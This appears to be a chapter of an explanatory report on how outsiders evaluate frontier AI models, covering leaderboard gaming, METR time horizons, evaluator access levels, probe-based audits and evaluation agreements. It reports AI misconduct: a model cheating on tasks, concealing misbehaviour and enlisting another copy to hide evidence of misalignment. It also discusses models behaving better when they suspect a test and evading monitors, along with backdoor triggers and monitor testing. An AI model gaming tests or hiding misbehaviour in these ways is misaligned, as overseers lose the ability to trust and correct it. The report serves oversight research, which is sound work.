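Arena's operators argued similarly in their reply that any developer could test models before release, that the leaderboard showed the score of the released model, and that picking the best candidate was not cheating. This is a fair answer when the variants differ in quality. If they don't, the advantage from picking the top scorer fades only if Arena scores the released model on new votes.

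Singh and colleagues also found that developers had unequal access to data. A developer that runs its own model receives all the prompts that Arena's visitors send it and can train on them. They estimate that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the data, partly because Google's and OpenAI's models appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while those of Reka, a small company, never appeared in more than 3.3%. Old prompts are useful because some recur, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

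To measure how much such data helps, the team trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. They compared each with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users. The model won 23.5% of comparisons with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% Arena data, and 49.9% with 70%. Its scores on MMLU did not improve, so the gain seems specific to Arena's kind of question. Arena's operators objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes. The experiment shows that a developer could gain from the data, but not how many places it would gain on the real leaderboard.

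Arena listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had almost disappeared from battles without notice. A retired model keeps the score it earned on old questions, which can distort its former opponents' scores if visitors begin asking different ones. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the whole ranking.

The study recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, with no option to withdraw them. This is close to the compulsory disclosure that Bolton and colleagues proposed for credit ratings. The study also recommended that Arena set a public limit on private variants (three at a time, for example), retire open and closed models on equal terms, select models for battles more fairly, and publish a full list of retired models.

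Arena had already promised to tighten its policies after the Llama 4 launch. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which reached second place. When Arena tested the version Meta released, it came 32nd.

### METR's time horizon

Votes and exam scores are hard to translate into practical ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, an attempt to measure that ability using the time tasks take humans. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled human two hours, though the model itself usually finishes much faster.

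METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then fits a curve to each AI model's results. For a task that takes a human *t* hours, the estimated chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on 3-hour tasks. If *b* is 0.5, it reaches 80% only on tasks of 45 minutes or less. Two models with the same horizon can therefore differ greatly in reliability.

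The horizon also doesn't show how much a model's success rate varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The estimates depend on the choice of curve and tasks, and reasonable people could choose differently. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that other plausible curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. When METR expanded its task set for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its estimate for GPT-5 rose 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell 57%, although neither model had changed.

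Because METR publishes its analysis code and data, outsiders can check its results. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed human attempts raises time horizon estimates by 28–47%, but the time it takes horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every variation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend seems more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate.

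### When models outgrow the tasks

METR's time-horizon estimates have become less certain as models have improved. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that in early 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to half, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress. Few tasks in the set were long enough for Opus to fail reliably, so METR had little evidence for locating that length.

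In May 2026 METR added an early measurement of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people that long.

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating created another difficulty when METR tested the model before its release in June. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if METR leaves out those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Even counting cheating as failure could understate what the model would have achieved by honest means.

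*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models did worse on tasks where success is hard to check. Models designed new evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

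METR has also tried measuring cost instead of time. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a human and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. Below it the AI is cheaper, and above it the human is. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, starting from an already highly optimised entry. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* gives horizons between $0 and $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. This approach doesn't run out of tasks in the same way, since further improvement is usually possible. However, the figure used for human cost, about $2,500 per 1% speedup, is a very uncertain estimate.

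A developer can measure its models on work that outsiders never see. Nobody outside OpenAI, for example, can rerun the measurement in its *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The figure was 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These rates suggest a time horizon of a few hours, well below METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, which came out eight months earlier. The two estimates need not conflict, because METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while real research is messier.

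### Terms of service, bans and blocked tests

A tester who uses a developer's service accepts its terms, which commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards. Testing whether those safeguards work requires such attempts. The developer's monitoring system may flag the tester as an attacker, and the developer can close the tester's account.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that fear of suspension or a lawsuit discourages researchers from red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) and from publishing the results. It proposes protections against both. Some developers run access programmes for researchers, but the developer chooses who gets in.

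The proposal has two parts. Under the legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting flaws. Under the technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend their accounts for such research. Universities or other independent bodies could vet the researchers, or the developer could offer a transparent way to appeal suspensions.

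Companies have moved furthest on the legal part of the proposal. OpenAI extended its protection for security researchers to academic work on model safety after seeing a draft. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting software flaws, published a standard legal safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. The technical part is harder because a researcher and a criminal may send the same prompts. Independent vetting would help developers tell them apart, but someone else would then decide who may probe their models.

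Even with a secure account, safeguards can interfere with a test. The public version of Astra withholds the advanced hacking functions that OpenAI gives to selected testers. An outsider can find out what an ordinary customer could do with it, but not what someone could do after stealing the model and removing its safeguards. A refusal is also ambiguous, since the model may lack the ability or may be declining to use it.

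Testing through a developer's service also gives the developer a copy of the questions. METR will run private tasks on an open-source model only if the provider agrees to store nothing. A small research group may have less bargaining power, and once its questions are in a company's logs, it has to trust the company not to train on them.

Outsiders cannot test unreleased models without the developer's permission. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). It could do so only because the companies gave it access.

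### What open weights change

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone with enough hardware run the models privately. The developer then can't close a tester's account, read the questions or change the model halfway through a test. Testers can examine the model's internal workings and retrain it to stop refusing, which helps them find out whether it is able to do the tasks it refused. They can also repeat an experiment on the same model years later. US government testers have used downloaded weights to evaluate Chinese models.

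The developer still decides whether to publish the weights, when, and in which version. Weights do not come with a list of the training data, so testers may be unable to tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer. Testers also cannot learn from the weights how many variants the developer tried or the results of its own tests. The developer's commercial service may add filters and tools that the downloaded model lacks, so results for one may not apply to the other.

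Large models are expensive to run, so many testers rent them from a hosting company instead. They then have to trust the host too. METR, for instance, has to find one that runs the model correctly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their flagship models, so outsiders cannot test the most capable systems this way.

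## What an evaluator can learn at each level of access

An evaluator needs the developer's consent to see more of a closed model than a paying customer sees. Black-box access lets the evaluator see only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access also includes the model's internal workings, and grey-box access includes some of them. Some questions depend on information outside the model, such as its training data and the company's records.

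### What each level adds

An evaluator who sees only text can learn how the model responds to the prompts they thought to try, but can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous reply in one run out of 1,000, an evaluator who repeats the prompt 300 times has a 74% chance of never seeing it.

Word probabilities show how likely the model was to answer differently. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, and then picks one. If the dangerous reply is a single word with a probability of 0.001, an evaluator who can see the probabilities can find it with one query. Long replies are harder to check because the same dangerous content could be worded in many ways.

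Seeing a model's reasoning helps an evaluator tell whether the model is unable or unwilling to answer correctly. The chain of thought behind a wrong answer may show the model working out the right one and then deciding to withhold it. But the written reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model produced the answer.

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Evaluators can train a probe, a small program that predicts something from these numbers, such as whether a reply is a lie. They can then test whether the activations contain information that contradicts both the model's answer and its written reasoning.

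Fine-tuning a model (training it further on new examples) lets an evaluator remove its refusals, as testers of open-weight models can already do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that this gives a more reliable upper limit on the model's abilities. The limit matters most for models that customers can fine-tune themselves or that a thief might copy.

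An evaluator with access to the training data can check whether it included a test's answers and which dangerous subjects it covered. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites a 2025 auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the result doesn't show how much the training data contributed.

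An evaluator with access to company records can learn about the developer's conduct, such as whether its monitors cover every place it uses a model internally, or what staff did after a warning. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

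An evaluator may get a higher level of access without the levels below it. METR sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for six days to investigate that incident. They had seven agreed questions to answer and could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues.

### Versions, time and queries

Developers also choose which version of a model the evaluator gets. A "helpful-only" version has not had the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. They can also switch off the separate filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous prompts and replies. Even an evaluator who sees only text can then measure what the model is able to do. Comparing these versions with the public one shows how much of the protection comes from the safeguards. Checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, can show when an ability first appeared.

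A higher query limit lets an evaluator detect rarer behaviours. In the example of the one-in-1,000 reply, raising the limit from 300 queries to 3,000 would cut the chance of missing it from 74% to 5%. Limited computing power similarly restricts evaluators who want to run long tasks, fine-tune the model or analyse its activations.

With one to three weeks, evaluators can reuse existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. According to Charnock and colleagues, they usually lack time to design new tests, build tools for a particular model or repeat failed runs. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got about a week.

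Longer access has drawbacks too. The developer has to assign staff to supervise it and may have to delay the release. The model may also change so much over four weeks that the evaluator tests a different version from the one the public gets.

One form of access can sometimes make up for a lack of another. Word probabilities reduce the random variation in a score, so an evaluator who has them needs fewer runs and less time. But extra documents are of little use to an evaluator who has no time to read them.

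### Three packages of access

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3. They propose AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models with significantly greater abilities, and AL3 for the largest advances or when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Text, visible reasoning, checkpoints, versions without safeguards | Word probabilities, fine-tuning, control over how the model picks words, the filters' responses | All activations; gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output; freer fine-tuning; direct testing of filters |
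| Training data | Main topics included and excluded | – | Detailed contents and how the developer selected them |
| Use after release | Standing instructions, tools and permissions | Settings and non-public tool connections | Full design of the software around the model |
| Developer's own tests | Brief statements about the results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List, design and performance figures | – | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules for staff access |
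| Time | At least 20 business days | – | More than 20 business days |

At the lowest level, the evaluator may get little more than the developer's word about internal results. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Such a statement might alert an evaluator to a problem, but the evaluator can't check it without the underlying reports.

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly achievable for developers today. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a closed model, so AL3 rested largely on research with open models. The few days that Apollo and SecureBio had with Astra were too short to meet the standard for any level, even the lowest.

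The definitions of the levels are not yet settled. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three levels but puts raw chains of thought and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues put both in AL1. A developer that advertised "AL1 access" could therefore mean access with or without these two items.

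### Is black-box access enough?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that auditors should have white-box access and also "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built the model. Testers with only black-box access can try a limited number of prompts, and their choice of prompts reflects their own assumptions. They may also misjudge why a model behaved as it did, because they see its inputs and outputs but know little about its design.

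The case for white-box access is clearest for backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a model misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. If the trigger is a string of ten random letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities, so a tester has almost no chance of guessing the right one. With white-box access, the tester can use gradients to guide the search, or look for unusual activity inside the model. Neither method is certain to work, but both are better than guessing.

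This establishes that black-box testing can miss serious problems. It doesn't show how much an evaluator gains from deeper access on a typical task, and the gain may be small. Goyal and colleagues cite a study in which white-box methods for detecting deception only slightly outperformed black-box ones.

### How much access three simulated audits needed

Goyal and colleagues measured the gain by simulating three audits, each with a probe as the auditor. They varied three resources, which they called access (how much of the model was visible to the probe), data (how many queries the probe got) and compute (how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, the probe had). They ran each combination 64 times, changing random elements such as the probe's starting values.

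The first audit measured a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a bank's model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, the gap is 15 percentage points, or 0.15. In symbols, for a model *f* and a group label *A*, the gap is

|average of *f* when *A* = 1 − average of *f* when *A* = 0|.

The targets were 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two categories. Goyal and colleagues trained them on artificial data so that their gaps varied widely. The probe had 4 to 100 queries per estimate and 500 to 200,000 parameters.

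A larger probe reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a fairness gap depends on the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

In the second audit, the developer cheated by answering a query about one input with the model's genuine response to a similar input that got the opposite verdict. A bank could do this by giving an approved applicant's result when asked about a similar applicant it had rejected. The targets were 1,500 small classifiers, each queried 1 to 1,400 times, and the probes had 500 to 100,000 parameters.

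Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had.

Access to the raw score behind each prediction raised the average AUROC by 0.08. A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, and access to the last hidden layer, just before the output, added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first added 0.05, probably because it keeps information about the input that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per model. Increasing the probe size beyond the smallest sizes rarely helped.

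The third audit, lie detection, used four open-weight language models: Mistral-Small-3.1 24B, Gemma-3 27B, Llama-3.3 70B and Qwen-2.5 72B. Each model was told either to answer truthfully or to deceive, then judged whether statements were true or false. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. It was trained on 100 to 3,000 transcripts and had about 1,200 to 30,000 parameters.

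Access to one hidden layer, the one nearest the output, raised the average AUROC by 0.13. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. The other resources helped too, but less:

| Resources for lie detection | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised its score by at most 0.035. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, because the probe already scored 0.91 on Gemma from the reply text alone, compared with 0.78 on Mistral. An access rule based on tests of Gemma would have undervalued access to Mistral.

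### When data or compute can replace access

An auditor who wants to measure a fairness gap should usually ask for more queries before asking to see inside the model. A developer worried about trade secrets might well agree to allow more queries in place of internal access. In the manipulation audit, more queries could not replace deeper access for a probe that used only the model's predictions, because the predictions did not show which input had produced them.

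Lie detection falls between these cases. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 raised the AUROC by about 0.17 without access to hidden layers, but by only 0.06 with it. On average, the extra transcripts didn't make up for the lack of access, though for Mistral they could.

These comparisons assume that the lies in the audit are the same kind the probe was trained on. Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knew an answer after the user had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

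The probes did worst when a model under similar pressure gave a different answer from its usual one. They scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. For this kind of lie, detection was best with word probabilities alone and got slightly worse as hidden layers were added. More training transcripts also tended to make transfer worse. The extra information probably let the probes specialise in the lies they were trained on.

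A real auditor would probably have a harder task. Goyal and colleagues knew which replies were lies, so they could train their probes on labelled examples, but an auditor rarely has such labels for the behaviour that matters. Two of the three audits used tiny classifiers, and the cheating developer didn't try to fake the model's internal activity. The published charts also overstate how well each combination typically performs, because they show the best of the 64 runs on the test data.

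The results are a minimum for what an auditor can achieve with each combination of resources, because a better method might get more from them. The experiments also leave out fine-tuning, training data and company records, which could also help an auditor. "Compute" here means the size of the probe, so the small effect of compute doesn't mean that an evaluator can do without the computing power to run a frontier model for weeks.

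### The security objection

Developers have reason to worry about sensitive material leaving their control. A rival or a hostile state with a copy of the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Training methods could help a competitor build a similar model, and an evaluator's notes on how to defeat a safeguard could help criminals.

Hurel and colleagues assessed these risks for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts from evaluators, developers and other organisations. The researchers rate the risk of theft as high when an outsider can read a model's internals and medium when the outsider can only query it. Query access still carries some risk because someone can train a copy on the model's answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models.

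Experts rated permission to change a model's internals as the highest overall risk, since an outsider could remove safeguards or insert a backdoor. They also ranked access to training data high, because it shows how to rebuild the model's abilities. These ratings are judgements, not measured rates of harm.

Most of the cited incidents have nothing to do with evaluation, and none involves an evaluator stealing a model. The closest is from 2023, when Meta gave approved outside researchers copies of its LLaMA model and the full model weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is a good argument against handing out copies, but a weaker one against letting evaluators work on the developer's own machines.

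The simplest safeguard is a secure room on the developer's premises, where evaluators can read sensitive documents, under escort if necessary, on computers that don't let them export files. Other industries already do this. Another option is remote execution, where evaluators send instructions to the developer's servers and get back the results. This lets them study activations or fine-tune the model without holding the weights.

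The results can still reveal secrets. In 2024, researchers worked out details of a commercial model's internal structure from its word probabilities. Hurel and colleagues therefore recommend giving evaluators only the functions that a particular test needs, logging their sessions and making their credentials expire automatically. These controls protect the developer but put the evaluator at some disadvantage, because a developer that logs every session can see what the evaluator is looking for.

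Privacy-preserving tools such as secure enclaves are meant to protect both the evaluator and the developer. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that can prove which program it is running while hiding its contents from the computer's operator. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum) announced that Google had used enclaves to test a Gemini model. The enclaves hid the test prompts from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators.

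OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes the software that coordinated the test. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran unpublished prompts from MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own. Both parties had to approve the code before it ran. Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had tried the software in 2024, but only with a public model and public data.

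MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Carly Tryens of AVERI calls the enclave a middle ground between sharing everything and sharing nothing. The pilot largely solves the problem of developers seeing private test questions. Evaluators learned no more about the model from this setup alone than they would have with black-box access, because they still ran prompts and got responses.

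Evaluators could in principle run white-box tests in enclaves too, but Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models, and testing the largest would be more demanding. Charnock and colleagues had noted in January that privacy-preserving tools still needed to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness makes good behaviour hard to interpret, because a model that can detect tests might behave well only when it detects one. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that evaluators need white-box access to address this problem.

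The problem has already affected evaluations of frontier models. In 2025, Apollo raised the concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception might have reflected its ability to spot tests. But suspecting a test doesn't always lead a model to behave well. In the UK institute's trials, Astra often suspected it was being tested and still went after forbidden targets in some runs. Suspicion may even make behaviour worse, if a model treats a simulated target as harmless to attack.

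Deeper access can help an evaluator partly correct for a model behaving better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model suspects a test in 800 of 1,000 runs and behaves perfectly in all of them. In the other 200, it misbehaves 20 times, a rate of 10%. An evaluator who sees only its actions would report a rate of 2% across all 1,000 runs.

If the evaluator can read the model's reasoning, they will find the suspicion mentioned in half of the 800 runs. Setting those 400 aside leaves 20 cases in 600, or 3.3%. A probe of the activations that caught 90% of the suspicious runs, with no false alarms, would leave 20 in 280, or 7.1%. Each step brings the estimate closer to 10%, but the evaluator can't tell how far off it still is.

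A probe that good may not exist. Evaluators would have to train it on runs where they already knew whether the model suspected a test, and it might not work in a new setting. The lie detectors that fell from 0.99 to 0.67 had a similar problem. An evaluator who can change activations could also try to suppress the suspicion and rerun the test, but the change might also affect other behaviour, so the cause of any difference would be unclear.

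An evaluator can partly avoid the problem by reading logs of a model's ordinary work inside the company, which show how it behaves when nobody has set up a test. But the logs cover only situations that have already come up, and a model may behave differently when it expects someone to read the logs.

### Why access is not yet evidence

In September 2026, leading developers committed to letting outside evaluators see their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that the results are useful. An evaluator can see a great deal and still be unable to say whether a model is safe.

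Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI under human control, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that evaluations reveal much beyond the specific settings they test. Anka Reuel added that moving from a single model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variation. Wider access gives evaluators more to examine, but it also means that results can depend on more details of the set-up.

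The evaluator's goal also matters. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from the developer's stated safety claims and try to verify or refute them. It warns that access may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. A developer could also leave its weakest points out of its safety claims, so evaluators would need the freedom to add claims it had not made.

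Suppose a developer claims that its monitor catches 95% of attempts by AI agents to sabotage its research. An evaluator with every log can count the attempts the monitor flagged, but the logs don't label the ones it missed. To test the claim, the evaluator could plant some attempts and see how many the monitor catches.

If the monitor catches all 20 of the evaluator's sabotage attempts, its true catch rate could still be as low as 86%, because a monitor with that rate would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. To rule out a rate below 95% with the same confidence, the evaluator would need 59 catches in a row. If a capable model would hide its sabotage better than the evaluator did, the monitor could pass this test and still miss most real attempts.

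## How an evaluation by invitation runs, from scope to publication

An evaluator needs the developer's agreement to run an unreleased model or plant sabotage attempts in the developer's systems. That agreement usually covers much more than access. METR attaches notes on the terms of its agreements with developers to several of its reports, so readers can follow its 2026 engagements from invitation to publication and work out what the developer could change.

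### The invitation and the questions

The developer first chooses whom to invite. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports since March 2023. Twelve are labeled "Partnership" and cover models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three are labeled "No company involvement" and cover models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. The list would omit any engagement that ended without a report, so an outsider can't tell whether a developer missing from it never invited METR or invited it and kept the result private.

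The developer also decides what kind of work to ask for. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds. In an independent evaluation, outside teams use their own methods to judge a capability. In a methodology review, they examine OpenAI's methods and evidence. In subject-matter expert probing, specialists try a model on realistic tasks from their own field and fill in surveys about how much the model would help an expert or a novice.

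OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss, its open-weight models. It had trained the models further to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the large developers could repeat this experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise it instead. OpenAI changed the training process after their feedback and reported publicly which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

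The next step is to choose the questions. For Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, METR (2026) tried to assess whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research and development (R&D) at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR did not check whether Opus 5.5 complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and its summary does not assess the model's alignment.

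A narrow scope is reasonable for a short evaluation, but the developer can describe the result more loosely than the evaluator did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 concludes that the model is far from substituting for the company's researchers and that internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. It adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". That statement at least concerns the subject METR studied. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, as outside testers, and in the next sentence calls Opus 5.5 the strongest model yet on Anthropic's own main alignment test. Someone who read only the announcement could easily assume that METR had backed the alignment claim.

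METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol three months earlier, in June, had a different scope. METR (2026) did give an opinion on one of the thresholds in OpenAI's framework, writing that it did not believe the model reached the Critical level for AI self-improvement. METR's evaluations of two models released in the same year can therefore differ considerably in scope.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) would make such differences easier to see. OpenAI asks evaluators to state which claim a test is meant to support. The claim may be that a model can do something when given strong tools, that its safeguards withstand a certain attack, or that it outperforms another model under equivalent conditions. OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment and doesn't address who chooses the claim. An evaluator can follow the playbook perfectly and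 still test a claim that was never much in doubt.

### Secrecy before the test begins

Evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement before OpenAI gives them confidential information. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts. One excerpt makes both the contract's terms and the evaluator's work product, including its findings, confidential. Another allows the evaluator to publish its work as non-commercial research only if OpenAI approves the publication in writing and the work leaves out any confidential information that OpenAI has not cleared.

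The contracts excerpted don't all impose the same terms, so an evaluator's freedom depends partly on which one it signed. One contract lets researchers publish results from the public version of a model without approval. It also ends most secrecy duties two years after disclosure, though trade secrets remain protected.

The term "non-public model" includes any version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the time the evaluator wants to publish. A launch lifts the restriction on non-public models for the version that customers receive, but not for an early checkpoint or a version without safeguards, both of which evaluators often request.

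METR also has its own secrecy rules, and *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model's capabilities, the evaluation's timetable and which developer METR is working with, and they discuss these only by codename. This protects developers from leaks about a coming launch, and METR would be unlikely to get another invitation if it were careless.

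But it also means that nobody outside knows an evaluation has begun, and such knowledge is the second condition for a useful second judge. A public register would conflict with these rules if it published its entries at once. An evaluator could instead file a sealed, dated entry with a neutral body, which would open it after the launch or after a fixed period. OpenAI's published excerpts contain no such arrangement.

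### Access and the developer's share of the evidence

METR had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days through an API, the interface software uses to send requests to a model. That is half the 20 days the AEF-1 standard describes as often necessary, but much longer than Apollo Research or SecureBio had with Astra. METR used five tasks, including a budget-limited version of the public contest to speed up the training of a small language model and a test of Opus 5.5's reasoning about conceptual arguments.

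For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final version, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the raw chain of thought. It also sent a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire about the company's main safety claims.

Developers' answers to questionnaires have become part of the evidence. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered during the evaluation of GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. A checklist can cover things that no test of the finished model would show. The answers are still the developer's account of itself, although a developer would take some risk by lying in writing.

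METR relied a good deal on OpenAI's information to reach its verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's cheating had left METR without a robust time horizon, so METR used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded from these that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and R&D, and so would not enable fully automated AI R&D.

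The conclusion is plausible, since a sudden leap in ability would probably have appeared on several benchmarks at once. But it is fairly weak as independent evidence, because METR's own measurement had failed to settle the question and METR then relied partly on information from the company it was evaluating. METR deserves credit for explaining this, because a reader who saw only the conclusion would have given it more weight.

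METR did not focus its testing of GPT-5.6 Sol on alignment, because METR thinks limited capability currently does more than alignment to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. It did comment on the model's misconduct, using its own observations and incidents OpenAI reported to it. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, often fairly overtly. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported this, since a company that catches such faults would probably also catch worse ones, such as a model systematically seeking power.

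METR accepts that, by this argument, it might become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model could have learned to evade detection. The reported incidents already gave some reason for concern, since they included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR also relied on OpenAI to tell it about the incidents. It wrote that a traditional predeployment evaluation cannot establish whether models are just getting better at evading the monitors, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

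### The developer's advice on how to test

A developer can influence testing by advising evaluators on the set-up. In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex because, it says, a poor harness can hide what a model can do. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on long simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction, which preserves the relevant parts of earlier work as a task goes on.

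The computing budget can matter as much as the harness. When the UK institute raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), performance on its simulated attacks improved by up to 59%. The scores were still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI therefore recommends treating such a score as a lower bound on the model's ability. A developer that supplies the tokens also has some influence over the result, because a small allowance can make a model look safer.

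When evaluators test for danger, the advice about Codex works against OpenAI's narrow interest, because stronger tools make its model look more dangerous. The advice is more questionable when evaluators compare companies. OpenAI suggests that evaluators could also use Codex as a shared harness for coding agents from different developers, but a model trained to work with Codex may then have an advantage over its rivals.

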